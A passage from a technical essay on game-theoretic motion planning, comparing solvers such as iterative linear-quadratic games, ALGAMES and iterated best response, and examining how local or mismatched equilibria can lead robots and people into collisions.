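| Gradient training of neural networks | Move each network's weights a little way downhill | Yes | Weights at a rest point, at best a local Nash equilibrium |

### Iterative linear-quadratic games

A game with linear dynamics and quadratic costs has a solution that a computer can find without any search. The iterative method replaces a hard game with a series of these easy ones:

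1. Guess the actions of the robot and the person, and compute the trajectory that follows.
2. Linearise the dynamics around this trajectory, so that a small change in an action produces a proportional change in the state.
3. Approximate each player's cost by a quadratic with the same slope and curvature along the trajectory.
4. Solve the resulting linear-quadratic game for both players' feedback plans.
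5. Run these plans through the true dynamics to get a new trajectory, and return to step 2 until the trajectory stops changing.

Milzman, Mao and Loianno (2025), in *Smooth Games of Configuration in the Linear-Quadratic Setting*, set out the equations behind step 4. Let z be the deviation of the state from the current trajectory, with dynamics ż = Az + B_R u + B_H w. Let Q_R and Q_H hold the curvature of each player's cost in z, and let E_R and E_H hold the price each player puts on its own control effort. If neither player pays for the other's effort, the coupled Riccati equations are

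$$-\dot P_R = P_R M + M^\top P_R + Q_R + P_R S_R P_R, \qquad -\dot P_H = P_H M + M^\top P_H + Q_H + P_H S_H P_H$$

$$M = A - S_R P_R - S_H P_H, \qquad S_i = B_i E_i^{-1} B_i^\top$$

The solver integrates them backwards from the final time. M contains both P_R and P_H, so neither equation has a solution on its own. In the simplified game, ½zᵀP_R z is the robot's value function, and its feedback plan is u = −E_R⁻¹B_RᵀP_R z. (If the approximated costs also have linear terms, each plan gains an offset.)

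The solver jumps to the equilibrium of the simplified game instead of taking small steps downhill, so it is not doing gradient descent. But the simplified game is accurate only near the current trajectory. If that trajectory passes a pedestrian on the left, the quadratic describes slightly wider or tighter passes on the left. Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *More Information is Not Always Better*, note that such methods find only approximate local equilibria when the setting is not truly linear-quadratic. Christie and Losey's worst-case planner also takes its first guess from a linear-quadratic game.

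The iterative method may also fail to converge. In *ALGAMES*, Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021) compared their solver with iLQGames, which implements the iterative method and discourages collisions with a penalty in the cost. In several runs the iLQGames solution oscillated without converging, even after they added a scheme to stabilise it. In two of three versions of an intersection scenario, they also had to raise the penalty tenfold because the solver otherwise stopped making progress before it met the collision constraints.

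### ALGAMES and the joint optimality conditions

ALGAMES treats an equilibrium as a set of equations to solve. For each player i, it adds the constraints to the cost in a function called an augmented Lagrangian:

$$L_i = J_i + \mu_i^\top D + \lambda^\top C + \tfrac{1}{2}\, C^\top I_\rho\, C$$

Here D measures how far the trajectory departs from the dynamics, and C collects the other constraints, such as keeping clear of other cars and staying on the road. The multipliers μ and λ weight the violations. The last term is a quadratic penalty of strength ρ. ALGAMES drops this penalty for any inequality constraint that the trajectory strictly satisfies and whose multiplier is zero.

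At an equilibrium, the gradient of each L_i with respect to the trajectory and player i's own actions is zero, and so is D. ALGAMES stacks these conditions into one system g(q) = 0, where q holds the trajectory, everyone's actions and the multipliers μ. It then takes Newton steps:

$$\delta q = -\,(\nabla g)^{-1} g$$

A line search shortens a step if the sum of the absolute values in g does not fall far enough. When the steps have converged, the solver adjusts λ according to the remaining violations, multiplies ρ by 10 and repeats.

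Newton's method solves for points where the slope is zero, so it can stop at a maximum as easily as at a minimum. In the left-or-right example without constraints, the two equations are 2(x + y) = 0 for the robot and 4y³ − 4y + 0.3 = 0 for the person. From x = 0 and y = 0.2, the first Newton step takes y to 0.067 and the second to 0.075, where the person's cost peaks between the two sides. The solver therefore forecasts that the person will choose the worst spot in the gap. Gradient descent from the same start would at least have reached the local minimum at 0.960.

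From the earlier example's starting point, x = 0 and y = 0.5, the outcome depends on the line search. ALGAMES accepts a step of relative length α only if it cuts the sum to below 1 − αβ times its old value, where β is a setting between 0 and 0.5. With β = 0.1, the solver accepts a long first step across the hump and finds the true equilibrium at y = −1.036. With β = 0.3, it rejects that step. If each rejection halves the step, the solver then accepts the shorter one and ends up on top of the hump.

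Newton's method also has the advantage of converging to any well-behaved solution of the equations from a close enough start, whereas gradient descent moves away from some genuine equilibria however close it starts. Le Cleac'h and colleagues claim this local convergence for each unconstrained problem in their sequence. They do not guarantee that the whole method reaches an equilibrium from an arbitrary start, and argue that one cannot expect an algorithm to do so in polynomial time when the collision constraints are non-convex.

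### Iterated best response

In iterated best response, the solver holds the person's plan fixed and optimises the robot's, then holds the robot's new plan fixed and optimises the person's. It repeats this until neither plan changes. Planners usually solve each of these trajectory problems with derivatives too, so the final pair is usually only a local equilibrium. It would be a global Nash equilibrium, by definition, if every optimisation found the global best response.

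Even when every best response is globally optimal, the solver's first guess can determine which of several equilibria it reaches. Suppose a robot and a person meet in a corridor with a wall on one side and windows on the other, and each only wants to avoid the other. If the solver first assumes that the person will walk by the windows, the robot's best response is to walk by the wall. The person's best response to that is to stay by the windows, so the process stops after one round. If the solver had first assumed that the person would walk by the wall, it would have stopped just as soon, with the robot by the windows.

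The alternation may also fail to converge. Le Cleac'h and colleagues say theory guarantees convergence only under extremely restrictive conditions. On a simple test problem with linear dynamics, ALGAMES reached a tight tolerance 4 to 10 times faster than iterated best response.

### Training neural networks

A planner can also store its plan in a policy network, which maps the state to an action, or store expected costs in a value network. If two policy networks are trained together, each by gradient descent on its own cost, their weights take the place of x and y in the previous section, and the same false rest points and cycles can occur.

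In *Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control* (2022), Agarwal, Fridovich-Keil and Chinchali trained a different pair of networks in this way. A forecaster predicts another car's movement from its recent history, and an adversary alters that history to raise the robot's control cost, with a penalty for large alterations. Because the overall cost is non-convex, they expected a local Nash equilibrium at best. A second-order method is guaranteed to converge to a local Nash equilibrium if one exists, but they judged it too slow and complex for their networks and used Adam, a standard first-order optimiser. Because Adam lacks this guarantee, they checked the derivatives after training.

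That check is worth making, but the stated conditions are the weaker form of the derivative test, with ⪰ in place of ≻, and a point can meet them without being an equilibrium. The trained forecaster still performed 30.14% better than the baselines on real lane-change data unlike its training data. A local solution can improve a robot's average performance without supporting any claim about the worst case.

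### How the starting guess picks a side

In an overtaking example from Engle and colleagues, the starting guess fixed the homotopy class of the solution. A local solver that began with the car following behind never found the overtake that a wider search did. To reach it, the solver would have to shift the trajectory out and forward past the other car, and the intermediate versions collide or score worse on the planner's objective. The example is a single constructed scene with an unnamed local solver, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how often planners miss an overtake.

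The starting guess can influence which solution a planner finds, though an engineer may not think of it as a decision. By default, ALGAMES starts from the trajectory that results if nobody steers, brakes or accelerates. At a junction, the car that would arrive first by coasting therefore crosses first in the guess, and a solver that makes local adjustments will tend to keep that order. If the two arrival times are close, a small error in a measured speed could reverse the forecast of who gives way. Planners also solve the game many times a second, and one that starts each time from its previous solution is likely to keep the same order even when the other driver has begun to do something else.

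Coasting can also produce an impossible starting guess. Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested ALGAMES on 1,000 versions of a three-car motorway merge, randomly making small changes to the cars' initial positions, speeds and headings, and it failed on five. Typically, the starting guess in these failures had a faster car drive through the car in front. To separate them, the solver would have had to move a car far outside the road temporarily, and the researchers suspect that the heavy penalty on leaving the road prevents this. The solver then stays at a local optimum in which the cars overlap. The researchers suggest rejecting such guesses or running the solver from several random guesses in parallel.

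In those five runs, the planner can detect the problem because the answer violates a constraint. The other 99.5% of runs kept constraint violations within 0.001 and the summed first-order error below 0.01. But a trajectory on the wrong side of a pedestrian, or a merge in the wrong order, can pass both tests. The success rate therefore measures how often ALGAMES converged, not how often a better equilibrium existed in another class.

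### A wrong value makes earlier decisions wrong

When a planner uses value functions, a local solution affects decisions that come before the encounter as well as the encounter itself. A Bellman backup computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, so if the solver got stuck in a local solution at a later stage, the backup uses the wrong value.

Extend the left-or-right example by one earlier decision. The robot can go to the gap, at a cost of 0.2, or take a detour that avoids the person and costs 0.8 in total. The robot's destination is now on the left, so its cost in the gap becomes

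$$J_R(x,y) = (x+y)^2 + 0.5\,(x+1)^2$$

For a given y, the robot's best response is x = −(2y + 1)/3, which gives it a cost of (y − 1)²/3. The person's cost is unchanged, and the solver again starts at y = 0.5 and descends to the wrong local minimum.

| | Solver's answer | True equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Person's position y | 0.960 | −1.036 |
| Robot's position x | −0.973 | 0.357 |
| Robot's cost in the gap | 0.0005 | 1.38 |
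| Total cost through the gap | 0.20 | 1.58 |
| Total cost of the detour | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The backup for the first decision is

$$V^0 = \min\{\,0.2 + V^1,\; 0.8\,\}$$

The robot would take the detour if it used the correct V¹ of 1.38, but with the solver's value of 0.0005 it goes to the gap. Once there, it moves to −0.973, the person moves to −1.036, and the robot's cost in the gap is 4.04. This brings its total cost to 4.24, when it could have been 0.80. The robot made its first decision by comparing both options exactly, without any local search, so a better optimiser at that stage would have made the same choice.

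Whether a solver overestimates or underestimates cost matters for safety. When a single agent minimises its own cost, a local minimum can never be lower than the global one. If nothing else goes wrong, a solver that gets stuck therefore overestimates the cost of later states, which makes the robot too cautious. In a game, the error can go either way because the solver's prediction of the other player may also be wrong. In the example, the solver predicts that the person will leave the left side free, so it assigns almost no cost to the dangerous option.

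Errors can also build up over time. With a single agent and no discounting, each backup carries over the error from the next step and can add more. If each step adds at most ε, the error after T steps is at most Tε. A general-sum game has no such simple limit, because a tiny error in the person's modelled values can change which action the person seems to prefer, which makes the robot's value jump.

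A planner can avoid the problem by solving the later stage exactly. Milzman and colleagues study two-stage games in which each player first chooses a setting for its vehicle, such as how strongly its controls act, and then plays a linear-quadratic game. The Riccati equations give the second-stage values and their gradients with respect to the settings. But the first stage can still be non-convex. In one of their examples, each of two players wants to hold its vehicle's speed while keeping the vehicles apart, and would prefer that the other give way. Gradient-based iterated best response converged to local minima in the settings from two starting points. For second-stage games outside this linear-quadratic family, Milzman and colleagues say a solver would have to approximate the values and gradients, so wrong later values become possible again.

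### Does looking further ahead help?

Model predictive control plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. A terminal cost at the end of the plan represents everything that happens afterwards. In *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to supply this terminal cost. They study a single robot, with no second player, which makes it easier to see how horizon length affects local minima.

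Their method is value iteration. It starts with a value function of zero and repeatedly applies

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min_u \big[\, j(s,u) + V_k(f(s,u)) \,\big]$$

subject to hard constraints. To save iterations, they plan over T steps at once, with V_k as the terminal cost, and then fit the network to the resulting costs. Value iteration provably converges to the true value function if every minimisation is global. But Jordana and colleagues use a gradient-based solver, so the proof does not cover what they run. They say that a larger T intuitively makes the solver more prone to local minima, and that in practice they had to tune T.

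A short planning horizon causes local minima of a different kind. In one study's main experiment, a robot arm had to move its hand back and forth between two targets with a thin, 76 cm rod between them. The controller planned ten 50-millisecond steps ahead, or half a second. Without a terminal cost, it got stuck trying to pass under the rod. Going over the rod has a higher cost at first, and the benefit comes too late to appear in a half-second plan. With a learned value function as the terminal cost, the arm went over the rod and reached the target. Both controllers used the same starting guess, so the guess does not explain the difference.

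A longer horizon can therefore help a planner find the way round an obstacle, but it also gives a local solver more places to get stuck. Only the benefit has direct experimental support here. When Jordana and colleagues varied the horizon, longer ones did better. In a pendulum task, for example, the total cost fell from 4.57 with a horizon of one step to 4.41 with 20. But neither the pendulum task nor their other horizon test, an arm reaching for targets, had an obstacle to pass on one side or the other. They also tried random starting guesses during training, which sped up convergence but not enough to make up for the extra computing time.

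With the learned values, the arm no longer avoided local minima reliably when the experimenters moved the rod into orientations outside the training data. It still avoided collisions because the controller enforces collision constraints separately from the value function. In a game, each backup would have to compute an equilibrium instead of a minimum, and the single-agent convergence proof would not apply.

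### Open-loop and feedback solutions

ALGAMES returns an open-loop plan, while the iterative linear-quadratic method returns feedback plans. In general-sum games, open-loop and feedback equilibria often lead to very different trajectories. With feedback plans, the robot's current action changes the state the person later reacts to, so the robot may gain by provoking a particular reaction. Open-loop plans don't include such reactions, so the robot can't exploit them.

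Gupta and colleagues show that the two kinds are much closer in zero-sum games, even with nonlinear dynamics and non-convex costs. The person's later reaction adds a term to the slope of the robot's cost, roughly

$$\frac{\partial J_R}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial s}$$

where the first factor includes the effect of w on all later costs. At an equilibrium, the person has already chosen w so that ∂J_H/∂w = 0. In a zero-sum game J_R = −J_H, so ∂J_R/∂w is also zero and the extra term vanishes. Gupta and colleagues prove this step by step, working backwards from the end of the game.

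Every local feedback equilibrium therefore meets the first-order and second-order necessary conditions for a local open-loop equilibrium. If it also passes the stricter second-order test for feedback games, it is a local open-loop equilibrium. In the other direction, a local open-loop equilibrium is guaranteed to meet only the first-order conditions for a feedback equilibrium.

The first-order match still holds when the players' controls have limits, such as a maximum acceleration, provided a standard condition called strict complementarity is met. When the person is at a limit, ∂J_H/∂w may not be zero, but the condition ensures that the person stays at that limit after a small change in the state, so ∂w/∂s is zero. Gupta and colleagues warn that this may not hold under more general constraints on the state. A required minimum distance between a robot and a person is one such constraint.

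The result is useful to a designer who models a worst-case human, because open-loop solutions take much less computation. But an open-loop plan and a feedback plan that produce the same trajectory can still behave differently once the person departs from it, since only the feedback plan responds.

The theorems also don't establish whether the equilibrium is global, because all their conditions concern derivatives along a single trajectory. The zero-sum game at the end of the previous section has only one step, so open-loop and feedback plans are the same there, and the false worst case at y = 0.960 passes the strict second-order test for both. If an open-loop solver and a feedback solver agree on a trajectory, that is therefore no evidence that they have found the worst case, since both can stop at the same local solution.

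## What happens when the person acts on a different equilibrium from the robot's?

A robot can hit someone even when its solver finds a true global Nash equilibrium, because the robot's plan is a best response only to the plan the solver predicted for the person. If a game has two equilibria, A = (u^A, w^A) and B = (u^B, w^B), the equilibrium conditions put no upper bound on J_R(u^A, w^B), the robot's cost when it acts on A while the person acts on B. This combination, an equilibrium mismatch, can be the worst outcome in the game.

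Zero-sum games escape the problem. If f is the cost that the robot minimises and the person maximises, the conditions for two global equilibria link up in a circle:

$$f(u^A,w^A) \le f(u^B,w^A) \le f(u^B,w^B) \le f(u^A,w^B) \le f(u^A,w^A)$$

The first and third steps hold because the robot cannot lower f by changing its plan, and the other two hold because the person cannot raise it by changing theirs. The chain begins and ends with the same value, so all four values of f are equal and a mismatch does not change f. This argument fails for local equilibria because their conditions cover only small changes of plan. In general-sum games, the robot and the person need to agree on an equilibrium.

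### Two race cars, two equilibria

*A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) gives a small example with two miniature race cars, each 12 cm long, one just ahead of the other. Each car can go straight, which is faster, or move aside. Each also has a third path, which neither would choose because it leaves the track. The cars are rewarded for metres of progress, so the costs below are negative when a car gets ahead safely. If the cars collide, each has a cost of 1. The leader's cost comes first in each cell.

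| | Follower moves aside | Follower goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader moves aside** | −0.83, −0.81 | −0.83, −0.86 |
| **Leader goes straight** | −0.88, −0.81 | 1, 1 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither car randomises. In both, one car goes straight and the other moves aside. Each car, whether leader or follower, prefers the equilibrium in which it goes straight itself. If each acts on the equilibrium it prefers, both go straight and collide. If each acts on the one the other prefers, both move aside and each loses only 5 cm of progress.

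Letting both drivers correct themselves may not help because, as Liniger and Lygeros point out, best responses can cycle in this game. After a near-collision, each driver's best response to the other's last choice is to move aside. Once both have moved aside, each driver's best response is to go straight again. Two people who meet in a corridor can get stuck in a similar loop when they keep sidestepping the same way.

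The racing example is not unusual. In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) study a human arm and a robot arm that reach for different blocks on a shared surface. Each arm's cost is the time it takes to finish, or infinity if the arms collide. They show that an equilibrium always exists as long as the robot has some path to its goal. In this equilibrium, the robot takes its shortest path and the human takes the shortest path that avoids it, or waits. If the human also has a path to its goal, there is an equilibrium with the roles reversed. So whenever the two shortest paths collide, there are at least two equilibria, and if each side acts on the one it prefers, both take their shortest paths and collide.

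### Agreeing on a rule beforehand

Liniger and Lygeros resolve the ambiguity with "rules of the road". If there are several equilibria, both cars use the one with the lowest cost for the car ahead. They also study a version in which only the follower's cost includes collisions. Going straight is then the leader's best choice whatever the follower does, so only one equilibrium remains.

Liniger and Lygeros ran 40-second simulations from 500 starting positions. The collision probability was about 0.46% when both cars took collisions into account and 0.54% when only the follower did. These figures don't measure the danger of the cars acting on different equilibria, because the simulation assumed that both carried out their parts of the same solution. Liniger and Lygeros attribute some of the collisions to a low-level controller that followed the planned path without checking for the other car.

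A rule for choosing an equilibrium also has to lead both sides to the same choice. If the rule depends on which car is ahead, two cars that are almost level may each measure themselves as slightly ahead and choose different equilibria. Engle and colleagues select an equilibrium by minimising a weighted sum of the robots' costs. At a four-way intersection, their planner sends Robot 1 first if Robot 1's weight is at least 0.5, and Robot 2 first otherwise. If Robot 1 used 0.51 for that weight and Robot 2 used 0.49, each would plan to go first.

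One proposal is for an outside arbitrator to set the shared objective, for example to settle right of way. Another is a mediator that privately recommends an action to each party. Traffic lights do something similar at junctions, but a robot and a nurse who meet at a hospital doorway have neither a mediator nor a weight that both know.

### Disagreeing about how much room to leave

A mismatch does not require a disagreement about who goes first or which side to take. Suppose a robot and a person have already agreed on sides in a corridor and need to step aside by at least 1 m in total. The robot steps x and the person steps y, at costs x² and y², subject to

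$$x + y \ge 1$$

If the person steps y metres, with y between 0 and 1, the robot's best response is to step 1 − y. Likewise, the person's best response to a robot step of x is 1 − x, so every split that adds up to 1 m is an equilibrium. Suppose the robot steps 0.3 m, expecting the person to step 0.7 m, but the person expects an even split and steps 0.5 m. Together they step 0.8 m, which is 20 cm short. The shortfall comes only from the constraint that the two players share, since everything in this example is convex and no solver could get stuck in a poor local minimum.

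Le Cleac'h and colleagues found the same structure in a driving problem with three cars. At one equilibrium with 17 active collision constraints, they counted 17 independent directions in which the solution might move while remaining an equilibrium. Two of these directions accounted for most of the variation, and each favoured one car at the expense of the others.

ALGAMES, the solver by Le Cleac'h and colleagues, chooses a split by giving both players the same multiplier for a shared constraint. They interpret this as a kind of fairness. In the corridor, the multipliers are 2x and 2y, so each player steps 0.5 m. But the result depends on how the designer scales the costs. If the robot's cost were 4x², equal multipliers would require 8x = 2y, and the robot would step 0.2 m and leave the other 0.8 m to the person. Two cars that run the same solver with the same costs will agree on a split,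 but a person has no reason to know which split the solver chose.

### Does replanning bring the two sides together?

A robot that replans can detect that the person isn't following the predicted path and compute a new equilibrium from the current positions. Two simulation studies tested whether replanning is enough, and their results seem to conflict.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues simulated two cars at a ramp merge from 100 random initial states. Each car ran its own copy of ALGAMES, and the researchers gave the two copies very different starting guesses. At first, the cars predicted significantly different futures in about a third of the cases, but this quickly fell to 2 in 100. In the case shown in the paper, each car initially planned to let the other go first, and after 0.2 seconds both planned for the car on the ramp to go first.

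Engle and colleagues tested agents that acted on different equilibria without replanning, and most cases ended in collisions. They then let each robot observe the others' new positions and solve the game again at every step. Almost all scenarios still led to a collision. The exceptions were cases with simple geometry, such as two cars that started far apart on a racetrack.

| | Le Cleac'h and colleagues | Engle and colleagues |
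|---|---|---|
| Agents | Two simulated cars | Two or three simulated robots |
| Source of the mismatch | Different starting guesses | Each robot picks the equilibrium that is best for itself |
| Time between plans | About 14 ms on average in a similar merge | One planner step, which lasts 1 second |
| What they counted | Different predictions | Collisions |
| Result with replanning | From about 33 in 100 to 2 in 100 | Collisions in almost all scenarios |

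Most of the difference probably comes from the source of the mismatch. A starting guess affects which equilibrium a solver finds, but it doesn't commit the car to that equilibrium. Le Cleac'h and colleagues explain that one equilibrium may stop being feasible, for example because the car can no longer brake hard enough or would leave the road. Both solvers then move to the remaining one.

In the other experiment, each robot chose its favourite equilibrium again at every step. Seeing the other robot move forward does not change a robot's favourite, as long as that equilibrium is still feasible. Both robots can therefore keep claiming priority until neither has room to give way.

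The time between plans may also matter. At 10 m/s, a car travels 14 cm in 14 ms and 10 m in a second, so a robot that plans once a second has far fewer chances to correct itself than one that plans every 14 ms. Neither study varied the selection rule and the planning rate separately. A useful experiment would run the same solver at the same rate and change only whether each agent picks its own favourite equilibrium.

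The two sets of results also measure different things. Le Cleac'h and colleagues counted differing predictions, so it counts as a mismatch when both cars yield, even though that may be harmless. A mismatch that lasts only 0.2 seconds can still be dangerous if the cars are close. Because the researchers created the disagreements on purpose, the initial rate of one third doesn't estimate how often disagreements happen on roads. The final rate of 2 in 100 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 7%. In these persistent cases, each car's plan stayed fairly constant, so waiting longer might not have helped.

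Engle and colleagues give no trial counts or collision rates, so readers cannot convert "almost all" into a probability. Their design is also close to a worst case, since real drivers do not all insist on the outcome that suits them best. But it includes conflict between two parties who each want to go first, which different starting guesses alone do not.

They also suggest that mismatches could explain some crashes between human drivers, citing reports that a driver's failure to judge another's path or speed contributed to at least 13% of accidents in the United States and 11% of fatal accidents in the United Kingdom. This is a conjecture, because the accident category does not separate mismatches from other errors. For example, a driver who misjudges the speed of an oncoming car may be right about who should go first but wrong about the time available.

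### Might people settle for local equilibria as well?

A defender of local solvers could reply that people don't search every possible plan either. Someone approaching a gap may just adjust their current path until small changes no longer improve it. A local equilibrium could then predict their behavior better than a global one would.

Geiger and Straehle (2020), in *Learning game-theoretic models of multiagent trajectories using implicit layers*, use local equilibria mainly because they are easier to compute. They say that local equilibria seem at first sight to approximate rational behaviour less well than global ones, but found that they often match the intuitive possibilities in traffic, such as which car merges first. They suggest that a local equilibrium can be seen as a form of bounded rationality, or that small errors may push people into a situation where an equilibrium that was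 only local has become global.

The left-or-right example shows how this could happen. The person's best choice is to go left, to y = −1.036, and the wrong valley is on the right, at 0.960. Suppose the person has already drifted to 0.5. Going left now requires moving about 1.1 units further than going right. If the penalty for sideways movement is more than about 0.55 per unit, going right becomes the person's best choice. The solver that forecast "right" would then be correct, even though its original cost function omitted this penalty.

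Geiger and Straehle tested their approach on recordings of motorway merges. A neural network estimates two drivers' preferences, such as their desired speeds, from how they have moved so far. The method then divides the possible futures into regions, for instance by which car goes first and when the merge happens. Within each region, the problem is strictly concave, so it has a single best solution. That solution is a local equilibrium unless it lies on the region's edge. Other networks estimate how likely each region is.

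Geiger and Straehle measured the average position error over 7 seconds on 25 scenes from a public data set and 23 from a new one. On the public data, the error was 3.6 m for the basic method, 2.9 m for a version with extra assumptions about speed, and 5.0 and 5.2 m for two purely neural predictors. On the new data, the basic method's error of 3.7 m was no better than the neural predictors' 3.6 and 3.7 m, while the version with extra assumptions had an error of 3.2 m. Geiger and Straehle caution that the data sets are small.

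These results show that a game-based model can predict merging drivers fairly well from little data, but they don't show that drivers play local equilibria, because the comparison did not include a model in which drivers play the global one. The method would allow such a test because it uses a potential game. The highest point of the game's common function is a global equilibrium, so one could check how often drivers end up in a region with a lower peak. The evidence is also circular, because the network learns the drivers' preferences by making the predicted equilibria fit the recordings. It might have learned different preferences that made global equilibria fit just as well.

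An average position error also doesn't show how often the model predicted that the wrong car would go first, which is the error that leads to a mismatch.

Even if people do search locally, a robot that stops at the first local equilibrium it finds could settle on a different one from the person's, because the person's search starts from their own habits and position, while the robot's starts from an engineer's initial guess. Geiger and Straehle avoid this problem by computing several local equilibria and estimating the probability of each from the drivers' past movements. Their work is therefore better evidence for considering several possible equilibria than for trusting a single local solution.

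### Inferring which equilibrium the other follows

Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest addressing the persistent mismatches in their merge by having a car estimate which equilibrium the other car is following and switch to it. They credit *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020), by Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, with showing that this is feasible. That paper uses a particle filter, which keeps a set of hypotheses about which equilibrium the other agent is following. After each observation, the filter gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the observed movement well and gradually drops the others.

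Bansal and colleagues built a related method for their two arms and tested it with people. The robot repeats four steps until it has finished its task:

1. Sample several paths for each arm, and add the option of staying still.
2. Simulate every pair of paths, find the equilibria, and discard any that are worse for both sides than another equilibrium.
3. Estimate how likely each remaining equilibrium is.
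4. Carry out part of the most likely one, observe the human, and plan again.

The third step combines a social norm with an estimate of the individual's personality. For an equilibrium a, the norm's part is

$$p_n(a) \propto e^{-\lambda_n \min(c_R(a),\,c_H(a))}$$

where c_R and c_H are the two completion times and λ_n sets how strongly the norm counts. This favours letting the arm with the quicker unobstructed path go first. Suppose the robot needs 5 seconds if it goes first, and the human needs 4 seconds if they go first. The smaller times in the two equilibria are 5 and 4, so the norm favours the human. If both needed 4 seconds, the norm would not favour either, and the robot would have to rely on its estimate of the person.

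To estimate personality, the robot compares the movements so far with the equilibria it computed at the start:

$$p(a \mid H) \propto e^{-\lambda_\alpha\, d(a,H)}$$

Here, H is the history of movements, d is its distance from the equilibrium's trajectory, and λ_α is another setting. The robot can't compare the history directly with its newest equilibria, because they all begin at the current position. Instead, it uses the old equilibria to infer a personality type, which it assumes stays the same for the rest of the interaction.

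In tests with a simulated human, the robot had fewer than half as many collisions as the best of three simpler robots and finished faster. One of the simpler robots always acted defensively, one always acted selfishly, and one followed only the norm. The simulated human was also defensive, selfish or norm-following. The test therefore shows that inference helps when the human's behaviour falls into a few clear types, but it is weaker evidence that inference helps with someone who changes their mind halfway through.

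Bansal and colleagues then had people perform the task with other people and with the different robots. They report that their method performed similarly to two people working together. This test is more relevant than one between two solvers, but it doesn't show that the method is safe. People who reach across the same table sometimes bump into each other, and similar performance could include similar collisions. The experiment with quadratic costs described earlier, in which people converged to equilibria with an adaptive machine, doesn't show what happens when the person and the machine act on different equilibria, because its main games gave participants only one equilibrium to find.

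Acting on the most likely equilibrium can also be reckless. In the racing game, the leader gains 0.05 by going straight if the follower moves aside, but loses 1.83 if the follower also goes straight. Going straight is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the follower will move aside is above 97.3%. A robot that picks the likelier of two equilibria would go straight even if that probability were only 51%.

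If the robot starts with even odds and each observation favours the correct hypothesis by 2 to 1, it needs six observations to reach 97.3%. Early observations are often much less informative than that, because the movements in each equilibrium may be almost the same until the paths separate. The robot may have few options left by the time the person's choice is obvious.

Switching to the other party's equilibrium can also fail if both sides switch. Suppose both race cars are going straight. Each infers that the other is claiming priority, and both move aside. Each then infers that the other is yielding, and both go straight again. The method works best when one side keeps to one equilibrium long enough for the other to adapt, and a robot cannot count on a person to do that.

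A deeper problem arises when the person is not following any equilibrium on the list. The probabilities always add up to one, so one equilibrium can get a high probability even if all of them fit badly. The formula that Bansal and colleagues use depends only on the differences between the distances from the person's movements to each equilibrium. If those distances are 0.1 and 0.5, the robot becomes exactly as confident as it would if they were 2.1 and 2.5, even though in the second case the person is doing something quite different from both equilibria. A designer could add a check on the absolute distance so that the robot detects when no equilibrium fits, but the robot would still need another way to choose a safe action.

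### Preparing a branch for each equilibrium

The robot can delay committing to one equilibrium by using a contingency game, in which it plans a shared first stretch followed by a separate branch for each hypothesis about the person. The first stretch has to work with every branch because the robot will not yet know which hypothesis is right. The solution also includes the person's plan in each branch, so that plan can respond to the robot's.

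The left-or-right example again shows the arithmetic. Remove the person's preference for the left, so that the two equilibria put them at 1 or −1 and the robot on the opposite side. The robot starts at 0. It can move 0.8 sideways before it learns which side the person has chosen and another 0.2 afterwards, and the two must end up at least 0.5 apart. If the person goes right with probability p, the best position x₀ at the end of the shared stretch minimises

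$$p\,(x_0+0.8)^2 + (1-p)\,(x_0-0.8)^2$$

which gives x₀ = 0.8(1 − 2p). Each term is the robot's cost in one branch after it has used its last 0.2 of movement. With p = 0.6, the robot moves only slightly to the left, to −0.16. A robot that commits to the likelier equilibrium moves to −0.8 instead. The table shows the greatest separation each robot can still reach.

| Where the person ends up | Robot that commits | Robot with two branches |
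|---|---|---|
| Right, at 1 | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| Left, at −1 | 0.40 (unsafe) | 1.04 |
| Middle, at 0 | 1.00 | 0.36 (unsafe) |

The branching plan gives up some separation in the more likely case and stays safe in both cases it considers, but averaging the costs does not guarantee this. With p = 0.95, the best shared position is −0.72, and if the person goes left, the robot can get only 0.48 away. To make every branch safe, a designer has to impose the minimum distance as a constraint in each one. Here, that means the shared stretch must not go further left than −0.7.

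The plan also depends on the robot learning the person's choice in time. If the person hesitates, the robot reaches the end of the shared stretch without knowing which branch to take. The list of branches can also become very long. Geiger and Straehle note that the number of local equilibria in their driving scenarios can grow exponentially with the number of agents. In the corridor where two people can split a sidestep in any proportion, no finite list contains every equilibrium.

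The last row of the table shows a harder problem, in which the person stops in the middle to read a message. This follows neither equilibrium, and the plan has no branch for it. The robot that hedged between left and right has stayed near the middle and cannot get far enough away, while the robot that committed too early happens to be safe.

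## Does planning for the worst-case human avoid the problem?

A robot can plan for the most harmful thing a person could do instead of guessing which equilibrium the person has in mind. If its plan stays safe against every behaviour in a stated set 𝒲, it is safe whether the person goes left, goes right or stops in the gap. Such a plan seems not to need an accurate forecast, but the robot still has to find the most harmful behaviour in 𝒲, and that search can also get stuck at a local solution.

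### Why safety depends on the upper value

In the zero-sum version of the game, an imagined person tries to raise the robot's cost. For a fixed robot plan u, the worst-case cost is

$$\phi(u) = \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} J_R(u,w)$$

and the upper value is the lowest φ(u) that any plan achieves. Suppose the designer has arranged the costs so that every trajectory with a collision costs at least C. Then any plan with φ(u) below C is safe, because the real person's behaviour w is somewhere in 𝒲 and J_R(u, w) cannot exceed φ(u). The plan does not have to be the best one available.

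The lower value gives no such assurance, so Christie and Losey aim for the upper value. Their robot commits to a full sequence of actions before the imagined person responds. This errs on the safe side because it is more pessimistic than reality, where the robot replans at every step.

Christie and Losey reached this position in a March 2026 revision of their paper. The first version, *Safe Interaction via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025), aimed for the game's Nash equilibrium and wrongly claimed that a zero-sum game has only one. Such a game can have several equilibria, and may have none if the players can't randomise. In the revision, they accept that the upper and lower values can differ, and describe the robot as a leader in a Stackelberg-style game.

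### An incomplete search makes a plan look safer than it is

Whatever method the robot uses to look for the worst behaviour, it ends up with some ŵ in 𝒲. Since φ(u) is the maximum over all of 𝒲,

$$J_R(u,\hat w) \le \phi(u)$$

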